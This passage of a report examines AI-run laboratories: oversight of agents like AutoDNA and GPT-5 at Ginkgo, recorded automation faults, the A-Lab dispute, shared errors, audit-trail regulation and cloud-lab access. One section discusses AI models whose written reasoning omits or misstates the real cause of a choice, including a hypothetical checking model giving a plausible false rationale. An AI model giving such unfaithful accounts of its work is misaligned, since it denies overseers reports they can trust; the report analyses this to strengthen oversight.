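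Chen accepts much of the objection, but describes what the laboratory would need more than what it already has. Chen also doesn't specify what the person in the loop would check. During the storage run, AutoDNA carried out a hardware step about every 64 seconds, day and night. One person could not watch this for eight days, and most of the steps would be routine movements of tubes and liquids. Approving the plan before the run is more realistic, especially if the system needs new approval whenever it changes a machine, a reagent or a reaction time. This would also fit James Zou's call to screen experiments before they run.

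A pause button is useful mainly when someone can tell that a run needs to be stopped. A robot arm holding a tube in the wrong place could trigger an alarm, but a reaction running for the wrong length of time would look normal on a monitor unless the screen showed the intended time.

### Narrow and broad authority

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Aspuru-Guzik, 2026) describes an agent that chooses measurements and interprets the results, while software controls which actions it may take. Any action that changes the laboratory's state must be authorised and validated, and leaves a record that people can audit. In a project to find a good way to make an organic dye, people set the limits, and the agent submitted measurement jobs, flagged failed experiments and ranked the options. Its ranking matched that of a conventional script, and chemists confirmed its interpretation of the data.

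| | GPT-5 at Ginkgo | Aspuru-Guzik's agent | AutoDNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI chooses | Reagents and amounts in each well | Which measurements to run, within set limits | Procedure, reagents and instruments |
| What the AI writes | A plate description | Measurement jobs | Procedures and instrument code |
| Main check before a run | Schema check | Authorisation and validation | Code correction and simulation |
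| What a reviewer needs to read | The workflow and limits once, then the plates | The limits, then the record of actions | New procedures and code, plus any changes during the run |

Under Ginkgo's arrangement, the same reagent list, permitted volumes and workflow apply to every plate, so a reviewer who understands them can do most of the review in advance and knows roughly what any of the 480 plates could contain. Staff could fix the buffer problem for all later plates by adding one rule. But a mistake in the shared workflow would also affect every plate, and GPT-5 had no authority to change the workflow.

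AutoDNA's reviewer has a harder job because a new request can produce a new procedure and new code. An error could be in the plan, the instrument command, the program or a switch between machines partway through. But the agents can detect and repair some faults that a fixed workflow would repeat, such as the missing transfer. A broad system is also far more useful to a scientist whose experiment doesn't fit an existing template.

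Ginkgo's approach seems better for a laboratory that runs many versions of one experiment. It let GPT-5 search thousands of mixtures but left the machines' movements to people who knew the machines. AutoDNA's approach makes more sense for varied work, but its operators need to review much more, and the simulation covers only part of what they need to review.

The boundary can also move during a project. From the fourth step, Ginkgo's team gave GPT-5 a computer and access to the schema so it could use more of the experimental data. The unit-conversion error came from code that GPT-5 wrote, which suggests new tools can add new ways to fail even for a system with a narrow output. A reviewer who had approved the arrangement at the start would have had good reason to review it again.

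### What the builders leave uncounted

Employees or former employees of OpenAI and Ginkgo wrote the GPT-5 study, and the two companies paid for it. AutoDNA's creators wrote the AutoDNA study. These ties don't make the results false, and builders often know a system's failures best, but outsiders can notice things that builders miss. For example, the California-based A-Lab's 2023 paper on new materials needed a correction after other researchers questioned it, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*.

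Both teams also chose tasks with clear measures of success, such as whether a protein glows or whether a decoded quotation matches the original. Many experiments have no such check, so a wrong result could go unnoticed for much longer. AutoDNA's demonstrations involved DNA and RNA but not living cells or animals, which vary more and can change during a run.

Neither study gives a full count of failures. A laboratory considering one of these systems would want to know how many designs the checks rejected, how many runs stopped early, how often staff stepped in, and how many finished runs turned out to be wrong. Ginkgo's team reports two flawed plates, but the paper's main text gives no total for dispensing errors, even though the team sent records of them to GPT-5. For AutoDNA, Turner mentions "a few equipment failures" but doesn't say how many runs there were.

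*AI chemist improves reaction*, OpenAI's report on a later chemistry project, calls the work "near-autonomous" because chemists steered the project, corrected experimental details and repeated key experiments by hand. Their largest correction ruled out a solvent that might have reacted with some of the chemicals in the comparison tests.

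## Recorded faults in laboratory automation and how errors spread

Companies that build AI-run laboratories can choose which failures to publish. Faults in medical testing equipment are better documented publicly, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adds a record to a public database when a company corrects or removes a device. Hospitals and testing companies use many of the same liquid handlers as automated research laboratories. The records usually give the number of machines or boxes involved but not the number of successful runs, so they are evidence of how laboratory automation fails but not of how often.

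### Where the faults began

Some faults were already in the instructions. In 2021 the software for two of Abbott's coronavirus test kits had mixing settings that could make liquid overflow into neighbouring wells, so a sample without the virus might test positive. The FDA (2021) told laboratories to treat positive results as presumptive until they had the corrected software. RecallCheck's *FDA Recall #Z-0412-2026* concerns an error in the manual for a Beckman Coulter machine that prepares samples for cell analysis. The manual gave one cassette's dead volume, the liquid the machine can't draw up, as 750 µL instead of 1,582 µL. Someone who relied on the manual could be 832 µL short, which is about the volume of eight dye transfers in the earlier example.

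Other faults arose when software converted information from one form to another. A 2014 recall covered 657 units of software that carried results from instruments to laboratory record systems. The software could attach one patient's results to another patient, according to RecallCheck's *FDA Device Recall #Z-1680-2017*. Consumer Recalls USA's *Beckman Coulter Inc. recalls Intelligent Peri-Analytical Workstation* describes a narrower fault in software for printing consecutively numbered labels. The software mishandled numbers with several zeros in the middle and could print the wrong barcode, so a test using only the numbers 1 to 17 would have missed the fault.

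The best-documented device fault comes from UK Biobank, a health study of 500,000 people. Its machines divided blood and urine samples into about 15 million small tubes. Allen, Arnold and colleagues (2021) explain in *Approaches to minimising the epidemiological impact* that seals in the liquid handlers failed to hold a vacuum, and water from the machines mixed with some of the serum, the liquid part of clotted blood. Diluted serum gives a lower but still plausible reading.

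Automatic error recovery can make things worse. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-2198-2020* concerns a machine that responded to a detected clot by returning two-thirds of the sample to the patient's original tube, possibly with distilled water. The alarm worked, but this response could spoil the tube needed for a second test.

Some device faults are obvious. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Hamilton Microlab STAR Liquid Handler* (2026) covers a protocol-configuration tool that made the robots' software more likely to close by itself. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-1937-2026* (2026) shows that an earlier version of the tool had led to a recall for the same symptom less than three months before.

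Materials can be faulty even when the program and the robot are fine. In 2009, one cavity in a mould produced pipette tips that were too short to draw up or dispense liquid reliably. The FDA's *Class 3 Device Recall Microliter CORE Tips* (2009) lists 47 cases, which would hold 385,920 tips, but only some of those came from the faulty cavity. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall ML STAR Sample Carriers* (2008) concerns racks with the wrong barcodes.

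An error can also enter after the experiment, when someone interprets the results. In 2021 staff at the Immensa laboratory in Wolverhampton set the wrong threshold for a positive coronavirus test, according to the Royal College of Pathologists (2022). The laboratory therefore reported many infected people as negative. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) reported that the first sign of trouble was people getting negative laboratory results after positive rapid tests at home. Westgard QC's *Mass Diabetes Diagnoses in the UK* describes an error in the other direction, in which one company's blood test for diabetes began to read too high.

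The table shows how five of these faults came to light and how far they reached.

| Fault | How it came to light | Reach | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diluted serum at UK Biobank | Routine quality checks found low results for certain collection periods | 8.3% of serum results diluted by up to 10% | Allen and colleagues |
| Robot software closing, 2026 | The program stopped | 32 robots | FDA |
| Wrong barcodes on racks, 2007 | The instrument reported an error | 1,200 racks, judging by their serial numbers | FDA |
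| Wrong threshold at Immensa, 2021 | Laboratory results contradicted rapid tests | About 39,000 results, or a tenth of the laboratory's samples over six weeks | Health Business' *Errors at Wolverhampton testing lab led to incorrect reporting* |
| High diabetes readings, 2024 | Quality checks inside and outside the laboratories | An estimated 50,000 to 55,000 people misdiagnosed | Westgard QC |

None of these records attributes a fault to AI-written instructions. The cases up to 2021 predate the use of language models to write robot code. Programmers commonly used AI by the time of the manual error in 2025 and the software closures in 2026, but the notices don't identify who or what wrote the faulty material. The FDA gives the cause of the closures only as "software design".

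The two faults that triggered an error message or stopped the program probably did little harm. The other three gave no warning, and somebody found each one by comparing the results with something else, such as a rapid test or samples from another period. UK Biobank began its serum tests in November 2015, more than five years after it finished recruiting, so some of the diluted samples had probably been frozen for years before anyone could have noticed the problem.

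### The A-Lab's new materials

The best-known dispute over results from an autonomous laboratory is also about interpretation. The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders. In November 2023, its team reported in *Nature* that in 17 days it had made 41 of the 58 new materials it attempted.

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the laboratory worked. The team chose target compounds that calculations predicted would be stable. Machine-learning models trained on published methods proposed up to five recipes for each target, including the ingredients and the temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them and ground up the products. An instrument then shone X-rays at each product and recorded a pattern of peaks that roughly indicates how the atoms are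 arranged. Two more models identified the compounds from this pattern, and other software checked the match. If the target made up half or less of the product, an algorithm proposed a new recipe.

This is the only case in this section where AI models proposed the instructions, although they chose recipes and didn't write control code. Within days, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, argued that the software had misidentified many of the products, which would be a more serious problem than any in the recipes.

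Palgrave joined Leslie Schoop of Princeton University for a fuller analysis. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined the original 41 products and two more that staff had completed by hand. The A-Lab team had classed 36 of these 43 as full successes, but the critics found at least one serious problem with 35 of the 36. In 18 cases the proposed structure fitted the X-ray pattern very badly. In eight, the A-Lab team had tested the pattern against a different structure from the one it had predicted. Three materials were correctly identified but already known.

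The most common problem, in 24 cases, concerned the arrangement of atoms. One target was an oxide in which magnesium and nickel atoms each had their own fixed positions. Chemists already knew a similar oxide in which the two metals share positions at random. The fixed arrangement should produce extra X-ray peaks, but the A-Lab's sample didn't produce them. For some other targets, the two arrangements give almost identical X-ray patterns, so X-rays alone can't distinguish them. Leeman and colleagues concluded that the laboratory had found no new materials.

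Much of this arose because the database that supplied the targets represents every compound with its atoms in fixed positions. Software that looks for a match to such a target can easily misidentify a known disordered material as a new ordered one, and it will repeat the error with the next target of the same kind.

Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, replied in December 2023 with further measurements that he said confirmed the compounds. VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* describes this evidence as showing that the right ingredients were present, which would not settle how the atoms were arranged. Ceder accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better. "It was our objective to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve," he wrote in a post quoted by Chemistry World (2024).

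The formal correction came in 2026, according to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026). Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain in *Author Correction* that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform and not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. After reanalysing the X-ray patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 successes and called four inconclusive. The result went from 41 of 58 targets to 36 of 57, or 63%. These 36 differ from the critics' 36, which left out seven partial successes and included the two that staff had completed by hand.

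The critique and the correction partly address different questions. The corrected paper counts a synthesis as successful if it produces either an ordered or a partly disordered version of the target. The A-Lab did quite well by that standard. Leeman and colleagues asked whether the products were new, and the disordered versions often weren't. Novelty matters more for a laboratory meant to discover materials, and the correction no longer claims that the materials were new to science. The two groups may still disagree about individual samples that the critics explain as mixtures of known compounds.

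The PubMed Central copy of the corrected paper still includes the old claim of 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in a one-line summary below the abstract. A model that gathers facts from abstracts and summaries could easily pick up the wrong number.

In 2026, people set the A-Lab's direction and maintain its machines, but the robots run overnight without anyone in the room. If a rack jams or an ingredient runs out, work stops and a graduate student gets an alert, Scientific American reports. The student can log in from bed, check the cameras and try to fix the problem. This deals with faults that stop the work, but a misidentified powder wouldn't stop it.

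People are more involved in the laboratory's newer system for materials that react with air. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) describes a project with 352 samples in which GPT-5 agents proposed experiments and staff sealed the samples by hand before the X-ray measurements. The researchers could trace each proposal either to an odd result that an agent was trying to explain or to a pattern it had found. The number of samples that met both of the project's goals rose from one in the first 75 that the agents proposed (1.33%) to four in the last 75 (5.33%), too few to be confident that the agents were improving.

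### How small risks add up

Long protocols are vulnerable to error even when each step is fairly reliable. Suppose every step has an independent 1% chance of error. The chance that all 50 steps of a protocol go right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60.5%, so about 39.5% of runs contain at least one error. With 100 steps, about 63.4% of runs do.

The 1% error rate is only an illustration, but at that rate, a check that catches four out of five errors would cut the rate per step to 0.2% and the share of 50-step runs with an error to about 9.5%. Cutting that share to 5% would require an error rate of about one in a thousand steps.

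All of this assumes that errors are independent. At the other extreme, one wrong setting could spoil all 50 steps in 1% of runs and leave the other 99% perfect. Both cases average half an error per run, but the errors are distributed very differently.

| | Independent errors | One shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given step is wrong | 1% | 1% |
| Runs with at least one error | 39.5% | 1% |
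| Average number of errors in a faulty run | 1.3 | 50 |

Shared errors look better in this table, because far fewer runs are faulty. The difficulty is recognising the faulty ones.

### When every replicate is wrong together

Scientists often repeat a measurement in several wells, called replicates, to see how much the results vary. Suppose all 17 wells in the dye experiment should give a colour reading of 1.00, with a random variation of about 3%. A loose pipette tip delivers half the dye to one well, which then reads about 0.50. The other 16 are close to 1.00, so the faulty reading is easy to spot. Even if nobody notices it, the average falls only to 0.97.

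Now suppose the tips are fine, but a file shared by every run lists the dye stock at 10 grams per litre when the bottle contains 5. The robot dispenses the correct volume, and all 17 wells read about 0.50. The result looks reliable because the wells agree.

Adding wells doesn't reduce an error they all share. If the random variation is *s*, the shared error is *b* and there are *n* wells, the typical error in the average is √(*s*²/*n* + *b*²). More wells shrink only the first term. With a random variation of 3% and a shared error of 5%, going from 4 wells to 100 reduces the typical error only from 5.2% to 5.0%.

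Comparing results with something that doesn't share an error can reveal it. A control well made from the same mislabelled bottle would also be wrong, but one made from a separate bottle of known strength would reveal the error. At Immensa, the same threshold applied to every sample, so running a sample twice would probably have given the same wrong answer. The rapid tests used a different method that didn't depend on that threshold. The A-Lab's critics likewise compared its patterns with known disordered materials, which were missing from the database of targets.

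UK Biobank could find its dilution problem partly because the laboratory took tubes from the freezer in a nearly random order. Each batch therefore contained samples collected at many different times. A drifting analyser would have affected whole batches, so low results for samples from particular collection periods pointed to something that had happened when the machines first filled the tubes.

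A good comparison helps only if someone acts on it. Quality checks detected the high diabetes readings as early as April 2024, but laboratories reported them as an "intermittent issue", according to Westgard QC.

### Whether AI makes shared errors more likely

When one AI model writes protocols for many laboratories, a single mistake can affect all of them. Suppose 100 laboratories each write their own version of a protocol, with a 1% chance of making a particular mistake. On average, one laboratory gets it wrong, and its results disagree with the other 99. If all 100 instead use the same file from one model, with the same 1% chance of the mistake, there is a 1% chance that they are all wrong, and comparing their results would not reveal it. Scientists rely heavily on repeating each other's work, and a repeat is weaker evidence if the same model wrote both protocols.

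Real laboratories fall somewhere between these extremes, since their requests differ and a model can respond to the same request in different ways. But their faults may still overlap considerably. In the simulator test described earlier, five of the six models failed to open the doors of the same machines.

People also spread errors without AI. Beckman Coulter's manual gave every customer the wrong dead volume, and Immensa's staff set the wrong threshold. AI would add to this existing problem, though a model that checked manuals against measurements might reduce it.

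The main counter-argument is that automation prevents many human slips and records much more. UK Biobank's central laboratory turned about 6,000 collection tubes into 25,000 smaller ones every day, and its machines tracked which participant each one came from. People doing this by hand would almost certainly have mixed some up. Most of the serum had gone through six machines with eight tips each. After the seals failed, the machines' records helped statisticians look for periods when the dilution changed, estimate its size and partly correct the results. A technician who sometimes pipettes carelessly leaves no such record. However, the dilution did not affect the tubes that people filled by hand.

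This is a strong argument for robots and good records, but a weaker one for having AI write protocols, because a robot can keep the same log when a person writes the protocol. Logs are also more useful for tracing an error than for noticing it. In the dye example, the log would show 10 grams per litre for every run, just as the file does.

Software that searches for odd results has a similar weakness. One of the A-Lab's GPT-5 agents looks for samples that differ from chemically similar ones. It might find a single bad transfer, although it could also mistake the error for interesting chemistry. But if one wrong stock had affected all the similar samples, none would stand out.

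There will most likely be fewer errors overall, but a larger proportion of them will be shared. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. The test suggested earlier for AI reviewers could be adapted to count how often two authors, human or AI, make the same mistake when they write the same protocol.

Laboratories can guard against shared errors without waiting for that test. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* argues that instruments should report evidence that software can check. For example, the robot could measure the dye stock before the first transfer and stop if the reading didn't match the file. That single measurement would find the error that 17 replicates had missed, unless someone had calibrated the colour reader with the same mislabelled bottle.

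## Records: who wrote, changed and approved a run

Measuring the dye stock before the first transfer would show that the bottle was too weak, but an investigator would need an audit trail to find out who had entered the wrong concentration. The trail has to contain more when AI is used, because a model may have drafted, changed and translated a protocol before anyone read it.

### Tracing one pale plate

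Suppose a student asks an AI system to put 100 µL of blue dye in each of 17 wells. The student also lists the dye available, but types 0.17 mL instead of 1.7 mL. One model drafts a protocol with 100 µL per well. A second model checks the draft against the list. The wells need 1,700 µL in total and the list has only 170 µL, so the second model lowers the volume to 10 µL per well. The code passes its simulation, a supervisor approves the run, and every well comes out pale.

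With complete records, an investigator can work backwards from the instrument log to the original request. The log lists 17 transfers of 10 µL. The code and the intermediate representation also have 10 µL, but the first draft has 100 µL. The record of edits shows that the checking model changed 100 to 10 because of the 170 µL in the student's list, and the original request contains the typing mistake.

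The table shows what the investigator would be unable to establish if one of these records were missing.

| Missing record | Question without an answer |
|---|---|
| Original request | Did the student ask for 100 µL or 10? |
| Model and version | Which other runs might have the same fault? |
| Intermediate forms | At which stage did 100 become 10? |
| Edits and reasons | Did a person or a model change the volume, and why? |
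| Checks passed | Did the simulation cover this version or an earlier one? |
| Approver | Who agreed to the run, and which version did they see? |
| Code executed | Did the robot receive the approved program? |
| Instrument log | Did the robot complete all 17 transfers? |

A laboratory can recreate some missing records, such as code generated by fixed rules from a saved intermediate representation. It has to save a language model's output, however, because the model may answer the same request differently the next day, and its provider may have withdrawn it by the time anyone investigates. If the system also learns from earlier runs, as AutoDNA does when it reuses successful procedures, the laboratory needs a copy of the material stored from those runs too. Changes to that material could alter the system's behavior even if the model's version number stays the same.

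The records also have to refer to the same run. A supervisor might approve a file called "dye_final" an hour before somebody saves a new version under that name. A checksum, a short code that software calculates from a file's contents, can prevent this confusion. Changing 100 to 10 anywhere in the file would almost certainly change the checksum. If the approval and the robot's log each include a checksum, the investigator can compare the two to check whether the robot ran the approved version.

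Even when the records are complete, a log with 17 transfers of 10 µL doesn't prove that 10 µL reached each well, because many instrument logs record the command the robot received.

### What the rules for medicines require

The strictest record-keeping rules come from medicines regulation. In the United States, Part 11 of the FDA's regulations, *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (eCFR, 1997), sets conditions for trusting electronic records as much as paper ones. It covers electronic records that other FDA rules require and those that companies submit to the agency under the main US laws on food, drugs and public health.

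Part 11 requires a secure, computer-generated audit trail that logs each operator action that creates, changes or deletes a record, along with its time. A change must not hide the earlier value, so someone investigating the pale plate would find both 100 and 10. A signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as authorship, review or approval. Each signature belongs to one individual, so an AI agent apparently couldn't approve a run in its own name.

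When the FDA wrote these provisions, the operator was normally a person at a keyboard. Part 11 doesn't mention models or prompts. A company could arguably comply with a trail showing that a software account changed the volume at 14:05, even if nobody had recorded the model's version or instructions. IntuitionLabs' *21 CFR Part 11* (2025), a vendor's guide, explains that the FDA uses discretion in enforcing some of the audit-trail provisions, but not the underlying rules that require the records.

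The European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011) is the EU's counterpart to Part 11. It is part of the EU guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), the standards for making medicines, and applies to the computer systems used in that work. It leaves more to the manufacturer's judgement than Part 11 does, since the manufacturer uses a risk assessment to decide whether to build in an audit trail. Staff should document the reason for any relevant change or deletion. When data move to another format, validation should include a check that their value and meaning haven't changed. This provision predates language models, but it suits the translation of a protocol into code quite well.

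The 2025 draft revision of *Annex 11*, published by PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, is stricter. It would require a system to record who made each change, when and why, along with the old and new values. However, the draft requires automatic logging of "all manual user interactions". The supervisor's approval clearly counts as one, but the edit the investigator most needs to find, the checking model's change from 100 to 10, may not.

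PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a companion draft on AI, covers models that don't learn during use and always give the same output for the same input. It puts these models under change control, which requires a manufacturer to document and assess every change. It excludes large language models from critical GMP applications, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. A manufacturer following the draft could not let a language model write the control code for a critical step in making a drug. In less critical work, a qualified person would be responsible for ensuring the model's output was suitable.

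That exclusion may be lifted. The European Medicines Agency's *Multistakeholder workshop on expert contributions to artificial intelligence guidance development* (2026) describes support among those consulted for potentially allowing generative AI. At the workshop, held in June and July, the agency asked experts whether safeguards and human oversight could make generative AI acceptable, and whether some critical decisions should remain off limits to it.

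Neither draft appears to have become final by late 2026. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) set a target of sending both texts to the Commission in the fourth quarter of that year, but EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, gave early 2027 as the expected publication date for Annex 22. On 4 November, Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* still described it as a consultation draft. The revised Annex 11 may take longer. GMP Publishing's conference report *European GMP Regulations* (2026) reported about 2,900 comments on it, with the detailed review still to come. Manufacturers therefore probably still work under the 2011 version of Annex 11.

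### Why a cloud laboratory may owe nobody a record

Good laboratory practice (GLP), despite its general name, is a specific set of rules for safety and other non-clinical studies. Under eCFR's *§ 58.1 Scope*, the US version covers studies that support, or are meant to support, applications for research or marketing permits for regulated products. A toxicity study for a new drug application would normally qualify, but a student's dye experiment would not.

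Whether these rules apply depends on what the work is for, so they may cover some of a robot's runs and not others. They usually don't apply to a university group testing an idea, because it isn't making a medicine or preparing an application to a regulator. The same is true of a company trying thousands of mixtures to find one that makes a protein cheaply, as in the GPT-5 project at Ginkgo, unless it later wants to use the results in an application. Much of the research that suits a cloud laboratory is exploratory work like this. Universities and funders may have their own requirements, but these vary.

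Contracts can partly extend the rules to outside suppliers. The 2011 Annex 11 requires formal agreements that set out their responsibilities, and the PIC/S draft keeps the manufacturer fully responsible for work it outsources. A cloud laboratory with pharmaceutical customers will probably have to build proper audit trails for them, and could then offer the same system to its other customers. A laboratory that serves only academic researchers has less reason to pay for such a system.

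Some regulated laboratories still use equipment that has no audit trail. In a survey by the Japanese quality-assurance society JSQA (2026), its German counterpart described such equipment, which relied on a paper log instead. Some of it would not be replaced because nothing suitable was on the market or the price was too high. The French response also mentioned cost, along with risk assessments and written procedures for the affected equipment.

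Applying the full medicines rules to every experiment would be excessive. A scientist who changes a volume six times in an afternoon would soon start typing "optimisation" as the reason each time. Saving each version of the protocol, the model's output and the executed code takes much less effort, since software can do it without interrupting anyone. These records would answer most of the questions in the table, but they wouldn't show what the experiment was for. There is little reason for the medicines rules to require this information, because they exist to protect patients and the quality of data.

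### A model's account of its own work

AI systems can write far more explanation than most scientists would take the time to write. How useful that explanation is depends on whether someone can check it against another source.

The repair log that Li and colleagues built into LabCompiler is fairly easy to check. In the dye example, the log would point to the 170 µL in the materials list. The investigator can find the number there and ask the student whether it's right, without knowing what happened inside the model. The log covers accepted repairs, so it is less informative about those the system tried and rejected.

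A notebook in which a model explains why it chose a design is harder to use. The explanation could be scientifically wrong, which an expert might notice, or it could be scientifically sound but not the actual reason for the choice. Suppose the checking model writes that it chose 10 µL "to conserve dye", when it actually copied the number from a similar protocol in its memory. Conserving dye is sensible, so the investigator would probably accept the explanation, examine the instructions about cost, and never search for other protocols with the same copied number.

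A language model's written reasoning can be detailed and still leave out something that affected the result. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. Both models are now old, and choosing an exam answer differs from designing an experiment, so the percentages don't carry over to a laboratory.

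Notes can be useful even if they don't explain the model's choices. GPT-5's remark about the uneven wells at Ginkgo was about the data, so people could test it.

An investigator can also test an explanation by running the model again with one thing changed. If the model still picks 10 µL after someone corrects the materials list to 1.7 mL, the list probably wasn't the reason. The test needs several repeats with each version of the list, because the model's answers vary. It also needs the original prompt, any documents the model had retrieved, and access to the same version of the model. Without those, the investigator may have only the notebook's account and no way to check it.

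### Accounts, permissions and protected logs

An audit trail can identify who took an action only if each user has a separate account. If four students share a login, the log can't show which of them ordered the dye run. The PIC/S draft treats shared accounts as a violation of data integrity unless they are read-only. It also calls for multifactor authentication, such as a password plus a code from a phone, when someone logs in to a critical system from outside. Users should have no more access than their jobs require, and people who do the regulated work should not also be system administrators.

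The draft was written for human users, but the same principles suggest how to treat an AI agent. If the agent works through the student's account, its edits will look like the student's. A separate account, linked to the person who started the task, would distinguish the agent's edits from the student's. The laboratory could let that account draft and simulate protocols but not approve them or alter the log.

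Anyone who can change a protocol without permission may also want to hide the change, so the log needs protection. Under the PIC/S draft, no user could edit audit-trail data. Only an administrator not involved in the regulated work could switch the trail off, and doing so would create an entry. *GLP: New Data Integrity Guideline*, a trade summary of OECD guidance, describes a similar rule for laboratories. A separate OECD position paper on GLP and IT security (2024) has sections on remote authentication, monitoring of internal activity, and unauthorised back-end changes, which bypass the ordinary user interface.

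Outsiders are also a threat. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *The Cyber Threat to Research Laboratories*, based on information up to November 2023, warns that an intruder on a laboratory network might make devices operate in unintended ways or manipulate research results. The Centre considers criminals seeking money the most likely threat. In a 2021 case, ransomware encrypted a laboratory's systems after a student downloaded pirated software, and the laboratory lost a week of research data. A backup on a separate network would help preserve the audit trail in such an attack.

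Cloud services complicate record-keeping because the laboratory may not control the model. If a provider updates a hosted model overnight, the next day's protocols could differ without any change in the laboratory's own records. EMA asked its experts how manufacturers could track such changes and preserve independent audits when they use cloud-based AI. A reasonable minimum for an ordinary research laboratory is to use a fixed model version where the provider offers one, and to save the version identifier with every run.

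### Approving more than anyone can read

Automation improves traceability, as UK Biobank's machine records showed. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* argues for "audit-grade execution and verification". Machines are much better suited than people to supplying the execution records.

A run can have more steps than an approver has time to read. At ten seconds a step, reading all 11,382 steps of AutoDNA's storage run would take almost 32 hours. An approver who signs after five minutes has accepted responsibility for the run but can't have checked most of it. The audit trail would show a name, a time and the word "approved" whether or not the approver had read every step.

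People can also read every item and still miss the problem. In Pharmaceutical Online, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a drug company whose AI tool rated the risk of manufacturing incidents. Each rating looked reasonable, and the quality team approved them all. When Bhandari and the client compared several months of ratings, they found that one site's incidents were always rated medium or low, though some should have been rated high. The model was trained on data from a site that made sterile products. This site did packaging, so its reports lacked the words the model associated with high risk.

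This is one consultant's story, without figures, but it supports both sides of the argument. Individual approval failed repeatedly, and the stored records made it possible to find the failure later. A laboratory could similarly compare the volumes in a month of AI-written protocols with the volumes scientists had requested. That comparison would reveal the pale plate and any other run in which the checking model had made the same kind of change.

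Under the PIC/S draft on AI, a company that tests a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision should monitor that person's training and consistency, as it would for any manual process. A laboratory could do this by occasionally adding a harmless protocol with a known mistake to the approval queue. If supervisors approve half of these, their signatures provide much less protection than the laboratory thought. The test would take time and might annoy the supervisors, but software testers accept this kind of checking as normal.

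Reviewers also need less to read. The PIC/S draft of Annex 11 says that reviewing every entry in an audit trail may not be effective, and recommends focusing on the riskier ones. The same approach could work before a run. Software with fixed rules could compare the final protocol with the request and list every difference, along with any new reagent or instrument. For the dye run, the supervisor would see one line: "Volume per well: requested 100 µL, now 10 µL." A model could write a more readable summary, but it might leave out an important change.

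Such a list shows only the kinds of difference that someone programmed it to find, and it can't help if the request itself is wrong. The laboratory should therefore save the list with the approval, so that an investigator can tell whether the supervisor saw the change to 10 µL and accepted it, or never had the chance to notice it.

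## Surveys of cloud laboratories and who could misuse them

An audit trail can identify the account that ordered a run, but it doesn't show how hard that account was to get. A laboratory that accepts anyone who fills in a form carries a different risk from one that deals with a few clients it knows well. Researchers' estimates of the number of cloud laboratories range from three to about a hundred.

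### Three services or a hundred laboratories

The highest estimate of the number of cloud labs comes from the author Rob Reid, who said on Sam Harris's podcast *Making Sense* that there were "dozens, maybe a hundred". In April 2025, researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, identified 15 cloud-laboratory organisations worldwide. A biosecurity researcher who answered Reid in 2026 named only three main services open to outside scientists and start-ups: Emerald Cloud Lab, Strateos and Ginkgo. The researcher judged that most of RAND's 15 organisations run automated platforms for their own staff.

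Much of the gap comes from definitions. The US government's framework for screening DNA orders defines a cloud laboratory as a highly automated one with varied equipment that people can operate remotely through software. It doesn't specify which people, so a drug company's in-house laboratory could qualify if its own chemists could run it from home. Counting such laboratories makes sense in a study of how fast automation is spreading, but it exaggerates how many are open to outsiders.

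Brockmann and colleagues thought cloud laboratories were less common than bio-foundries, automated centres that design and build biological systems. They found the first ones in the United States and Britain, followed by China, Canada and Singapore. One of their examples is Automata, whose website offers hardware, software and expert support to automation teams. That sounds more like equipping other laboratories than running experiments for customers.

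Even the laboratories that appear in every survey are only partly open. In 2023, Carnegie Mellon University described its cloud laboratory as having more than 130 pieces of equipment and serving its own researchers, partner universities and the local research community. Emerald's contracts reportedly start above $250,000 a year. Strateos still runs two automated laboratories in California, but it has been moving towards installing its software at clients' own sites.

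So RAND's 15 and the researcher's three can both be right, but three is more useful for judging how easily an outsider could gain access. The lower figure fits Tessa Alexanian's remark, quoted earlier, that starting with a cloud laboratory means establishing a client relationship. The number could change quickly, since Ginkgo launched its service only in 2026. One large service with easy sign-up could also matter more than a dozen closed ones. None of these counts shows how many customers each laboratory has or how many it turns away.

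### What needs an export licence

Brockmann and colleagues, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), wrote their paper mainly to help governments apply export controls. These laws require a licence to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The Australia Group, an informal body with 43 participants including every EU country, coordinates controls on items that could contribute to chemical or biological weapons.

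The paper considers what might need a licence at each stage of using a cloud laboratory. Physical samples are the simplest case. Sending a listed material to a laboratory in another country may require a licence, and so may sending a product back. Even an unlisted material can require one if the sender knows, or the authorities have warned, that it might be destined for a weapons programme.

Instructions and data are harder to classify. The lists cover information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled product, with exemptions for basic scientific research and public information. Brockmann and colleagues think the code a customer sends to a cloud laboratory could count as controlled information, but probably wouldn't. The results could count too, along with any analysis by the laboratory's AI software, but most of these results would be early-stage research, so they might be exempt.

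The blue dye is an easy case, because an ordinary dye isn't on the lists and 17 transfers reveal nothing sensitive. Other cases need someone who knows both the science and the law. Brockmann and colleagues report that newer companies often have weak compliance arrangements, or none.

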